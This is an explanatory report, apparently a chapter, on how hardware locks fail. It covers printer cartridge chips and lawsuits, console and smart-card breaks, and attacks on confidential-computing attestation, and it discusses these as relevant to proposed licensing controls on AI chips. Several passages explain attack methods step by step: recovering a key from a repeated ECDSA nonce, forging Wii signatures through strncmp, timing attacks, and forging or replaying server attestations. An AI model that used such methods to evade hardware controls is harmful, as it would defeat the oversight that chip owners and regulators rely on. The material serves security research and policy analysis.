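The 2025 price was less than 50 US cents. In Megain's *2025 Annual Report*, the chairman blamed the company's loss that year partly on a price war among Chinese chip makers. Printer makers had also launched fewer models, so Megain developed only 126 new chips, down from 382 the year before. Competition from rival chip makers and a shortage of new printers evidently hurt Megain more than the locks did. In 2026 Geehy moved to take control of the company, according to RTM World's *Geehy to Take Controlling Stake in Megain*.

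As with modchips, many buyers share the cost of breaking a lock once. Reconstructing a chip at Anderson's price of $30,000 would add 3 cents to the cost of each copy if the company sold a million. At $1 million, it would add $1, about as much as Megain charged for a whole chip in 2024. A stronger lock could therefore make it unprofitable to copy the chip for an unpopular printer.

A stronger lock on a popular printer also keeps out rival companies that copy its chips, which increases the reward for the first company to defeat the lock. In 2012 Megain was the first to offer chips for several laser printers, and it had no competitor for a year. The profits helped it expand.

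The range of six to 18 months covers only the chips that companies managed to copy, so it may make the locks look weaker than they are. A similar exchange in Sony's PlayStation 2, called MagicGate, took longer to defeat. The console used it to recognise genuine memory cards, and Anderson reported that other manufacturers needed several years and millions of dollars to make compatible ones. The designers had kept the exchange simple, which left few mistakes to find, and had hidden half of it among the many transistors of the console's graphics chip.

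Printer makers have also kept most of their market. In 2019, compatible chips made up about 24% of cartridge chips in China by volume. The locks may explain part of this, but many customers probably prefer the original brand anyway.

### Lexmark v. Static Control

Printer makers could also sue to stop the copying. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, bans the sale of products that get around technical protection for copyrighted works. In July 2002 the computer scientist Peter Gutmann wondered on a cryptography mailing list why no printer maker had used the law against companies that made replacement chips (Gutmann (2002), in *New Chips Can Keep a Tight Rein on Consumers*). Lexmark sued Static Control under the DMCA that December.

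Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount if customers agreed to use them once and return them. To enforce the agreement, the printer and the cartridge's chip each calculated a code with a public hash function called SHA-1, and the printer stopped working if the codes differed. Static Control sold a chip called Smartek that passed this check, so other companies could refill the discounted cartridges. Static Control boasted that guessing the code would have taken even the fastest computer years, so it evidently used a quicker method.

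The printer also copied a small program from the chip, 37 or 55 bytes long depending on the printer, and used it to estimate how much toner was left. Before running the program, the printer calculated a checksum from all the program's bytes and checked it against a value stored on the chip. Static Control copied the program exactly, including three letters that Lexmark had inserted from its stock symbol.

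According to Recycling Today's *Court rules in favor of Static Control over ink cartridges*, a district court banned sales of the Smartek chips in February 2003 while the case continued. The Sixth Circuit appeals court overturned the ban in October 2004 in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*. The ban therefore protected Lexmark for about 20 months, slightly longer than a new chip design normally does.

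The copyright claim depended on whether Static Control could have written its own toner program. Copyright generally does not cover code that a competitor has to copy exactly to make a compatible product. The district court thought Static Control could have changed the program and found a matching checksum in at most 256 attempts. Static Control's expert testified that this was "computationally impossible" without more information about how the check worked, and Lexmark did not rebut him. The appeals court accepted his evidence and concluded that Static Control had needed to copy every byte to pass Lexmark's second check, which weakened Lexmark's copyright claim.

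Lexmark's DMCA claim failed because the company had not encrypted the printer's main program, so anyone who bought a printer could read it from the memory. Lexmark had argued that the exchange of codes controlled access to this program and its other copyrighted software. The Sixth Circuit compared this to a house with a lock on the back door but none on the front. It contrasted Lexmark's system with CSS, which encrypts the contents of DVDs. A printer maker that encrypted its software might therefore have a stronger case.

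The decision concerned only the temporary ban, but it was hard for Lexmark to recover from. The court refused to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it. A copyright lawyer quoted in eWeek's *Supreme Court Wont Hear Lexmark Appeal* called the reasoning on the DMCA a real setback for the company. Another appeals court had ruled in 2004 that the DMCA did not stop a company from selling compatible garage door remotes.

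Static Control also sued Lexmark under competition and advertising law, alleging that Lexmark had told cartridge refillers it was illegal to use Static Control's products. The appeals court let the advertising claim proceed in 2012 (summarised in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Static Control Components, Inc v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc*, 2012), and the Supreme Court agreed in 2014. In 2017, in Lexmark's case against a refiller, the Supreme Court decided that Lexmark could not use its patents to control a cartridge it had already sold.

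These rulings left American printer makers free to build stronger locks, and chip makers largely free to break them. Ninestar later owned both sides of the original case. It had bought Static Control, and by 2022 it also owned Lexmark, as The Recycler's *Ninestar reports full year 2022* shows. It sold Lexmark to Xerox in 2025.

### HP's updates

If a printer is connected to the internet, its manufacturer can change the lock after sale. Copied chips are built to pass the tests their designers know about, so an update can add a test that genuine chips pass and copies fail. Pay-TV companies had used the same method against pirate cards.

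HP calls its cartridge lock Dynamic Security. In September 2016, several OfficeJet models began rejecting cartridges from other companies. Fortune (2016) reported that after complaints, HP offered an optional update to remove the block. HP's chief operating officer, Jon Flaxman, admitted that the company should have explained the feature better.

HP kept using Dynamic Security. An update in November 2020 introduced or reactivated it on more printers, blocking cartridges that had previously worked. HP argues that the feature protects customers from counterfeits and makes printing more secure, according to TechSpot's *HP settles lawsuit over ink-blocking printer update*. In March 2023 a customer complained that a printer, which used to warn about other companies' ink, now refused to print with it. This is one of several complaints in *HP Printer Ink Lawsuit Investigation*.

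Makers of replacement chips responded by developing a way to update their own chips remotely. RTM World's *Using Chip Technology to Control Consumer Choice* presented this as an answer to frequent firmware updates, although the magazine serves the companies that sell compatible cartridges and takes their side. A supplier that can repair chips already on cartridges doesn't have to throw away its stock every time HP changes the test. Epson's firmware updates also disabled replacement chips from Apex and Static Control, so refilled cartridges that customers had already bought could stop working.

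Refillers can also keep the original chip, which a test for copies should not reject. HP designs its printers to accept reused HP chips, but its Cartridge Protection feature ties a cartridge to the first printer it is used in. According to Static Control in RTM World's *Chips and Firmware Updates and Lock Out Strategies*, customers can switch off some of these restrictions.

The updates led to several lawsuits, one of which HP settled for $1.5 million. Another, filed in December 2020, ended in a 2025 settlement in which HP admitted no wrongdoing. Slashdot's *HP Escapes Customer Payouts in Printer-Bricking Lawsuit Settlement* reported that HP agreed to pay $5,000 to each of three plaintiffs and $725,000 in legal fees, but nothing to other customers. Owners of 21 models gained the right to refuse updates that contain Dynamic Security.

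HP could still use the feature on its other printers. It now warns buyers on most product pages that an update may block cartridges that used to work, according to RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement*. Most owners can refuse updates, but customers of Instant Ink, HP's ink subscription service, must accept automatic updates.

HP's financial penalties were small. The loss of trust is harder to measure, but it was not serious enough to make the company abandon the updates. Distrust can still make the updates less effective, because owners who expect an update to disable a cheap cartridge have a good reason not to install it. A printer, unlike a pay-TV decoder, usually keeps working if its owner blocks all updates, though the owner may then miss fixes for security flaws.

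### Canon's missing chips

In January 2022, Canon told some customers how to get past its own cartridge check. A worldwide semiconductor shortage had left the company without enough chips for its toner cartridges, so it began selling cartridges without them. ITPro's *Canon to sell chip-free printer cartridges as semiconductor shortage bites* reported that more than 50 office models were affected.

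The chips measured the remaining toner and, according to Windows Central's *Global chip shortage forces Canon to allow ink cartridges without chips*, verified that a cartridge was genuine. Many of the printers displayed a warning when an owner installed a cartridge without a chip. In *Interim Toner*, a notice to customers, Canon told owners to press "Close", "I Agree" or "OK", depending on the model, and continue printing. The toner reading might drop suddenly from 100% to 0%, but Canon said print quality would not suffer.

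Canon could sell cartridges without chips and leave the printers' software unchanged because these models let the user dismiss the warning. A printer that refused every cartridge without a valid chip would have needed a software update to accept them. The shortage did not force Canon to remove the check from its inkjet printers or smaller laser printers, whose cartridges still had chips. But on the affected models, users could no longer rely on the warning to tell another company's toner from Canon's own.

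## Was the cryptography broken, or the way it was built in?

Lexmark's cartridge chips used SHA-1, then a respected hash function, and as far as anyone knows Static Control got past them without finding a weakness in it. Many security engineers conclude from cases like this that locked hardware usually fails because of mistakes in building a good algorithm into a product, and rarely because the algorithm was weak. In *Console Hacking 2008*, marcan and bushing (2008) took this view of the Wii, whose design they considered pretty secure in theory. The rule matters for new locks because a company can adopt a good algorithm for free but has to get its own engineering right.

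### Counting the causes

The table sorts 31 well-documented breaks. A break counts as a weak algorithm or protocol if a flawless program on a perfect chip would still have failed. It counts as a side channel if the program gave correct results but leaked information while producing them.

| Cause | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm or protocol | 7 | VideoCrypt's picture scrambling, Dallas DS5002FP, CSS, HDCP, Mifare Classic, first Xbox (TEA check), Xbox 360 (disc check) |
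| Coding or key-handling error | 13 | First Xbox (key on a bus), Xbox 360 (hypervisor), Wii (keys in memory), Wii (hash comparison), PlayStation 3 (USB), PlayStation 3 (nonce), PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5, Switch, Switch 2, iPhone (Checkm8), AACS player keys, ROCA |
| Side channel | 5 | KeeLoq, Xbox 360 (timing), Minerva, EUCLEAK, PowerDVD's keys in SGX |
| Physical fault or intrusion | 5 | PlayStation 3 (Hotz), Xbox 360 (reset glitch), Xbox One, RP2350, NagraStar's card |
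| Leak by people | 1 | PlayStation 3 (service program) |

In the last case, Sony fixed the USB flaw that PSJailbreak used, but a leaked Sony service program let owners reinstall the older software, according to bushing and colleagues.

Several cases could go in another row. Hackers got their first CSS key from a careless manufacturer, but they got the others by exploiting the weak cipher. The person who posted HDCP's master key may have got it from an insider, although anyone could have calculated it since 2001. Microsoft used the TEA cipher for a job it was unsuited to, and even a perfect program would have had the same flaw. ROCA counts as a key-handling error because RSA itself is sound, but the manufacturer's method of choosing keys was arguably a weak algorithm. The number of weak algorithms or protocols in the top row would fall from seven to four if the first three cases moved out,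 or rise to eight if only ROCA moved in.

The rule is therefore mostly right, but it depends on what counts as "implementation". Coding and key-handling errors caused 42% of the breaks, and including side channels and physical attacks raises the share to 74%. The true share of physical attacks is likely higher, because the sample favours people who publish. Pay-TV pirates and makers of printer chips rarely explained their methods, and many probably read the secrets out of a chip in a laboratory.

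However the hard cases are sorted, nobody found a mathematical weakness in AES, RSA or a standard elliptic curve in any of the 31 breaks. Apart from TEA, the weak algorithms and protocols were all private designs for particular products.

### The PlayStation 3's constant nonce

Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with ECDSA, the scheme the YubiKey also uses. Each signature needs a fresh secret number, the nonce *k*, but Sony used the same one every time.

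Suppose Sony signs two programs with hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>. With private key *d* and the same nonce *k*, the signatures contain

*s*<sub>1</sub> = (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *rd*)/*k* and *s*<sub>2</sub> = (*h*<sub>2</sub> + *rd*)/*k* (mod *N*)

The number *r* depends only on *k*, so both signatures contain the same *r*, and anyone who compares them can see that the nonce was repeated. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key:

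*k* = (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>)/(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)

Putting *k* back into the first equation gives

*d* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>*k* − *h*<sub>1</sub>)/*r*

A toy example uses arithmetic modulo 23, where dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. Let *r* = 9, and let the two signatures have (*h*, *s*) = (4, 18) and (10, 10).

1. *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> = −6, which is 17 modulo 23, and *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub> = 8.
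2. The inverse of 8 is 3, because 8 × 3 = 24 = 1 modulo 23. So *k* = 17 × 3 = 51 = 5.
3. *s*<sub>1</sub>*k* − *h*<sub>1</sub> = 18 × 5 − 4 = 86 = 17.
4. The inverse of 9 is 18, so *d* = 17 × 18 = 306 = 7.

The second signature gives the same private key, since (10 × 5 − 10)/9 is also 7. With Sony's real numbers, a computer does this calculation almost instantly.

The fail0verflow team had already obtained the keys that decrypt Sony's programs by exploiting a second mistake in the console. To block revoked software, the console copied a list into protected memory. It used the length given in the list without checking it, so an oversized list overwrote the program reading it. Neither mistake was easy to repair, because Sony could not update the first stages of start-up on existing consoles, and those consoles would accept anything signed with the recovered private key.

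A nonce doesn't have to repeat exactly to expose the private key. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* described an earlier YubiKey bug that fixed up to 80 of the nonce's 256 bits, and showed that five signatures were then enough to find the key. With more signatures, four fixed bits are enough. The security firm recommended EdDSA, a related scheme that calculates the nonce from the message and a secret, so it needs no random number generator. This prevents Sony's mistake but creates a weakness for someone who can glitch the chip to exploit. An attacker who has the chip sign one message twice and disturbs one of the calculations can get two different signatures with the same nonce.

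### Checks that accepted the wrong program

The Wii's mistake was using the wrong function to compare hashes. To check an RSA signature, the console raised it to a public power *e* modulo *n*. For a valid signature, the result would be a fixed pattern called padding, followed by the program's 20-byte hash. The console ignored the padding and compared the hashes with strncmp, a standard function for comparing text. In the C programming language, a zero byte marks the end of text, so strncmp stops there and reports a match if everything up to that point was equal.

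marcan and bushing forged signatures in two steps:

1. They used a signature made entirely of zeros. Zero raised to any power is zero, so the console expected a hash of 20 zero bytes.
2. They changed unimportant bytes in their program until its real hash began with a zero byte, which takes 256 attempts on average.

The function reached a zero at the start of both hashes, stopped comparing them and accepted the program. Checking the padding would also have prevented this, because an all-zero result has no padding.

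Nintendo's first fix, released in March 2008, was nearly useless, and an almost complete one followed in October. A bootloader, a program that runs early in start-up, had the same bug. The Wii would run only a version whose hash matched one recorded in the chip at the factory, so Nintendo could not replace it on consoles it had sold. Nintendo also took a year to correct it in new consoles. Bushing and colleagues counted 30 million Wiis with a vulnerable bootloader, out of 73 million sold.

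The team had found the bug by reading the Wii's software, which it obtained through another oversight. When the console switched to playing games for the older GameCube, it blocked access to most of its external memory but did not erase it. The team used tweezers to interfere with the memory chip's address lines, which made other areas of the chip accessible. It copied all 64 megabytes, including the keys.

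The Xbox 360 compared hashes correctly, but the time it took revealed how many bytes matched. During start-up it compared a 16-byte keyed hash with a stored value one byte at a time and stopped at the first difference. An attacker who doesn't know the key can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that takes longest to fail, then move on to the second. Finding the whole hash this way takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, instead of up to 2<sup>128</sup>. In 2007 hackers used this method to reinstall an old version of the software with a known flaw. A program can prevent this attack by always comparing all 16 bytes before it gives a result.

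On the first Xbox, Microsoft's replacement for the 32-bit check that Huang criticised also failed. It used TEA, a small cipher, as a hash function, which Steil lists among Microsoft's mistakes. The new boot ROM fed the bootloader into TEA in place of a key. Each round of TEA adds one 32-bit piece of the key to one number and another piece to a second number, then combines the two sums with XOR. Flipping the top bit of both pieces flips the top bit of both sums, and XOR cancels the change. An owner could therefore flip certain pairs of bits in the bootloader without changing its hash. Hackers used this to change the destination of a jump so that the processor ran their code. Cryptographers had described this property of TEA in 1996, five years before the Xbox went on sale.

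The Switch's flaw was simpler, a missing length check. A USB status request should return two bytes, but the boot ROM copied as many as the PC requested, up to 65,535. A line of code limiting the size would have fixed the flaw.

### ROCA and Minerva

Certified security chips had subtler errors. An RSA key needs two large secret primes, and finding them is slow on a smart card. Infineon's library saved time by choosing only primes of the form

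*p* = *aM* + (65537<sup>*b*</sup> mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes. No number of this form is divisible by any of those small primes, so the card wasted less time on candidates that could not be prime. But *M* is so large that few choices remain for *a* and *b*. A random 256-bit prime made this way had only about 99 bits of real freedom.

Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published the flaw in 2017 and called it ROCA. They could recognise an affected key from its public half and then calculate the private key without touching the card. The calculation took at most about 97 days on one processor core for a 1,024-bit key and about 141 years for a 2,048-bit key. An attacker can divide that work among thousands of rented cores, so even the longer keys could be broken, though at high expense. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000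 identity cards until their holders updated them.

*Minerva*, by Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues at the same university, reports a timing leak of the same name in ECDSA signatures. Its main target was an Athena IDProtect smart card, which ran a loop once for each binary digit of the nonce. A nonce that began with zeros was shorter, so its signature took less time. Using only an ordinary card reader and a laptop, the researchers recorded 2,100 signatures, of which about 16 should have had nonces beginning with at least seven zeros. They then combined the partial information to find the private key. The whole attack took about 30 minutes.

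The card had passed certification, but the certificates covered less than a buyer might expect. The American FIPS 140-2 scheme did not require laboratories to test for side channels. One of the chip's Common Criteria certificates excluded ECDSA. An earlier one covered a library with a secure version of the signature function and a fast version. The card used the fast version, although the certificate warned that this version had no protection and was unsuitable for secret data.

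Independent testing has limits too. Jancar and colleagues found no timing leak in a card with Infineon's SLE78 chip, but cautioned that their tests might not be exhaustive. Roche later extracted keys from the same chip family with an attack called EUCLEAK, which measures the chip's electromagnetic radiation.

### When the algorithm was weak

Mifare Classic is the clearest case of a weak algorithm. Transport companies used NXP's contactless card for tickets, and employers used it for door passes. It relied on a secret cipher with a 48-bit key. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had worked out most of the cipher from microscope photographs of the chip. A machine that tests a billion keys a second could try every 48-bit key in just over three days, and every 40-bit key, the length CSS used, in 18 minutes.

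Attackers soon didn't need to try every key. In 2008, a team at Radboud University found that the cipher's structure let them calculate a key in under a second, from one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader. The card's random numbers were also only 16 bits long and depended on how long it had been switched on, so an attacker could make them repeat. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the team from publishing, and lost. By then NXP had sold about a billion of the chips. As with HDCP, the cryptography itself was weak, so more careful engineering could not have made the card secure.

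The Xbox One, by contrast, had no known mistakes in its algorithms or boot ROM code. Its security failed because Gaasedelen's glitches stopped the processor from running that code correctly.

### Would proofs or open designs have helped?

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program does what a written specification requires. It could have prevented about eight of the 31 breaks. These are the Wii's hash comparison, the Xbox 360's hypervisor flaw, PSJailbreak, Checkm8, and the flaws in the PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5, Switch and Switch 2. In each case, the program did something a reasonable specification would forbid, such as writing outside its own memory.

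An ordinary proof of correctness would probably not have caught the other flaws. Each of Sony's signatures was valid on its own, and Infineon's primes were prime. A proof that the Xbox calculated TEA correctly would not have shown that TEA was the wrong choice. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a machine-checked proof is highly sensitive to how people state the theorem, and that checking the statement often requires human experts. He was writing about mathematical proofs, but the same applies to proofs about programs.

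Proving that code doesn't leak secrets through its timing requires a more detailed specification, and a proof about the source code may not be enough. Trail of Bits pointed out that a compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, can reintroduce timing differences that the programmer removed. Glitches are even harder to account for in a proof, because most proofs assume the processor carries out every instruction.

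The effort required also limits how much code companies can prove correct. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, spent about 20 person-years on its proof, including the tools. A console's full operating system is far larger. A boot ROM like the Xbox One's is small enough, and a proof is most useful there because the manufacturer cannot correct mistakes later.

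Open designs have a mixed record. Secrecy protected Mifare Classic's cipher only until someone photographed the chip, while Raspberry Pi's public challenge exposed the RP2350's flaws within months and led to corrected chips. But publication helps only if capable people look and the designer then acts. Manufacturers kept using HDCP after researchers found a fatal weakness in the specification Intel had published. Reviewers can also miss flaws, as Infineon's evaluators missed EUCLEAK despite having access to the code. Openness also helps attackers, as Chen's talk helped Gaasedelen. A manufacturer gains most by inviting review before production, while it can still change the parts that will be fixed in silicon.

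### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Designers have long been able to treat standard algorithms as the safest part of a security system. AI systems began to weaken that assumption in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other sped up an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of the usual ten, and neither affected products in use.

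On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) made a more serious announcement in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, they do not depend on any manufacturer's mistake. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They planned to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027.

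That newer cryptography is called post-quantum because its designers meant it to resist quantum computers. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms.

The most likely target is P-256, a standard elliptic curve that many products use for ECDSA signatures. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected, because the NSA still accepted RSA and larger curves as a temporary measure but not the 256-bit ones. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified RSA and a larger curve.

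Later evidence favoured Valsorda. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites) that sign with P-256 keys. Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He explained that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a working system.

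The danger depends largely on how much computation the attack needs. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> operations. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, cites outside speculation that the new method needs between 2<sup>64</sup> and 2<sup>85</sup>. At a trillion operations a second, the lower figure would take about seven months and the higher one more than a million years.

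An expensive attack would still be worthwhile against a few very valuable keys. Google acted only against the keys of certificate authorities, each of which can vouch for any website, and Hurst (2026) inferred from this in *Where else does P-256 live?* that the attack is expensive. He put device makers' boot keys in the same group, since each one signs for many devices and lasts for years. An attacker who could calculate a private boot key from its public half could sign software for every device that trusts it, without opening or glitching any of them. That would be a class break, and a licensing scheme for AI chips that relied on one signing key would be exposed in the same way.

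A weakness of this kind is also harder to contain than a programming mistake. The Wii's bug affected only the Wii, but P-256 is common in products from many manufacturers. Companies can replace website certificates within months, whereas a device's signature scheme may be fixed in silicon. Petersson noted that YubiKey owners, for example, would have to buy a new key. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told organisations in its advisory to decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch.

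New hardware can avoid P-256. *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026) reported in September that the chip maker Altera was already selling configurable chips that check start-up software with ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards. But researchers have had less time to study these algorithms than P-256. Anthropic published a separate result in early December that slightly weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto reported that the result allowed no practical attack but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run.

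A designer who must fix the choice of signature scheme in silicon could require two signatures on every program, one from an older scheme such as RSA and one from ML-DSA, so that an attacker would have to break both. The main drawbacks are a larger boot ROM, a slower start and more storage. According to Hurst, a common version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 3,309 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA with a 2,048-bit key and 64 for P-256.

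## How have restrictions and enclaves on graphics and server chips fared?

In 2021 Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, sold graphics cards that deliberately slowed one kind of computation. Few mass-market products have been more similar to the controls now proposed for AI chips. Cryptocurrency miners got round the slowdown in stages over 14 months. The servers that hold AI chips already contain hardware for attestation, but by 2026 researchers could forge a server's attestation with $159 in parts.

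### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, people were buying so many graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia put a limiter in its new GeForce RTX 3060. When the card's driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, detected Ethereum's mining algorithm, the limiter cut the mining speed by about half. Games still ran at full speed. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, so it had a commercial reason to keep the two groups of customers apart.

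An Nvidia spokesman said miners could not remove the limiter just by altering the driver, because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another. Nvidia then released a driver without the limit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter |
| March 2021 | A test driver from Nvidia removes the limit |
| May 2021 | Nvidia starts selling a revised RTX 3060 that needs a newer driver, and extends the limiter to other models |
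| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner recovers about 70% of full speed |
| February 2022 | The hacking group Lapsus$ steals data from Nvidia and demands that it remove the limiter |
| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash releases software that restores full speed on most models |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |

The test driver appeared less than three weeks after the card. Nvidia withdrew it, saying it accidentally included code meant for internal development, but copies stayed online. The driver didn't help every miner, because it generally worked only if a monitor, or a plug that imitated one, was attached to the card. Nvidia could not take the driver back from people who had already downloaded it, so it had to change the cards it had not yet sold.

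Miners then found ways to avoid the full slowdown on the revised cards. The mining program NBMiner restored most of the speed, and another, T-Rex, split a card's work between Ethereum and a second currency that the limiter did not slow. When a limiter has to recognise a forbidden computation, owners can try to evade it by changing the computation. A licence that switches off the whole chip would not have this weakness, although the chip's manufacturer could still release the wrong driver.

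Lapsus$ said it had taken about a terabyte of data. It threatened to publish Nvidia's hardware files unless the company removed the limiter, and later demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. It also offered to sell a way round the limiter. Nvidia did not give in, and the group published some of the files, including two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look genuine. Nobody is known to have used the stolen data to sign altered firmware for the cards, which would have been much more serious. There is no public evidence that the theft helped NiceHash, which released its software ten weeks later.

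The full restriction on the revised cards lasted about three months, and a partial restriction lasted about a year. Miners had a strong motive to defeat the limiter, because a card without it earned roughly twice as much. Still, Nvidia needed the limiter only while Ethereum mining was profitable, and that mining ended four months after the full unlock. It is less clear that gamers benefited, since cards kept selling for well above list price throughout 2021.

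### Features reserved for professional cards

Nvidia has long sold similar chips to gamers and professionals at very different prices, and enabled some features only on the professional cards. Where software enforces these restrictions, hobbyists have often removed them. In 2013 one hobbyist changed a few resistors on a gaming card so that it identified itself as a professional model. In 2021 another published a program that let gaming cards use Nvidia's software for sharing one card among several virtual machines.

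Other differences are in the silicon. Gaming chips usually have far fewer circuits for the high-precision arithmetic that scientists need, and no driver can add them. This is the only restriction in this section that an owner can't remove, but the manufacturer can't remove it for an approved customer either, so it is no use for licensing.

### What the makers promise

To reassure cloud customers, who run programs on computers they don't own, chip makers sell trusted execution environments that shut out the server's operator. This is called confidential computing. Intel offers SGX, which PowerDVD used to protect Blu-ray keys, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers Confidential Computing on its AI chips. All of them use attestation to prove to the customer that the protection is on.

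Chipmakers promise that secure enclaves will withstand an operator who has taken over all of the server's ordinary software, but not one who opens the case. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reported that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude physical attacks, but that none of them states this prominently. Nvidia's publicity claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Goodin also found misleading descriptions of the protection from Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and more than a dozen other organisations.

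AMD's exclusions go further. Researchers used side channels to track how virtual machines on Intel chips used memory. In *TDXRay*, AMD classed all of these techniques as known and out of scope for its own chips too.

Protecting a server against physical attacks is expensive. The first version of SGX protected a few hundred megabytes of a PC's memory. It encrypted the same data differently each time and detected old or altered data. A server may need to protect a terabyte or more. To keep this much memory fast, chipmakers dropped some of the checks and adopted deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. Intel told Goodin that restoring full protection would add significantly to the cost of owning a server.

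Someone who can watch or disturb the wires between the processor and its memory may be able to exploit this weakness. Kuhn's attack on the Dallas security chip relied on a similar one.

### Four attacks on server memory

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. All four also require control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has.

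| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under $50 | DDR4 | Read and changed data protected by SGX; defeated SEV-SNP's attestation |
| WireTap | October 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Extracted keys that can forge SGX and TDX attestations; read keys protected by SEV-SNP |
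| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Forged a TDX attestation; also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on the older DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) explained that WireTap mainly read data, whereas Battering RAM mainly altered it. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work on Battering RAM, put the cost of that attack's module at less than 50 euros. WireTap's equipment cost more and included a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals.

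TEE.fail extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They built theirs with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand instruments. One version fits in a briefcase, and according to Goodin the physical attack takes three minutes.

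The team took signing keys from Intel servers that Intel's own system rated fully up to date. As in the PowerDVD attack, an attacker can use such a key to certify an unprotected program as protected, even on another manufacturer's processor. A key from one machine can be used this way on any number of others until someone notices and revokes it.

The researchers got around the protection on Nvidia's AI chips without extracting a key from a graphics chip. They took a genuine attestation report from a chip in another computer and presented it as their own, which worked because Nvidia's report was not tied to a particular virtual machine. They could therefore convince a user that a chatbot was running on a protected chip when they did not own one. Goodin reported that the weakness affected the H100, H200, B100 and B200. Nvidia could in principle fix it without changing the silicon, by tying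 each report to the machine that requests it.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. An attacker could let the customer check a legitimate server, then divert the customer's data to another one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

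*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made the physical part easier still. Its interposer runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install, and everything after that happens in software. The researchers dropped some of the processor's writes to memory, so that it kept using old data chosen by the attacker. On TDX, this let them start a virtual machine containing any program they liked and obtain a valid attestation that it was running an approved one. Intel's optional, stronger mode of memory protection blocked some of the attacks but not the forged attestation.

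The $159 price is based on building ten devices and excludes labour and research, but the team has published the designs, so others don't have to repeat the research. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack to alter data on an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read it.

### How the makers replied

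Intel and AMD declined to treat the 2025 attacks as flaws in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research did not change the company's view that such attacks were out of scope. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to Battering RAM, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both said the company planned no mitigations.

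Nvidia said its chips were at less risk because of physical security at data centres and protections such as Intel's TDX, one of the systems that TEE.fail had just defeated.

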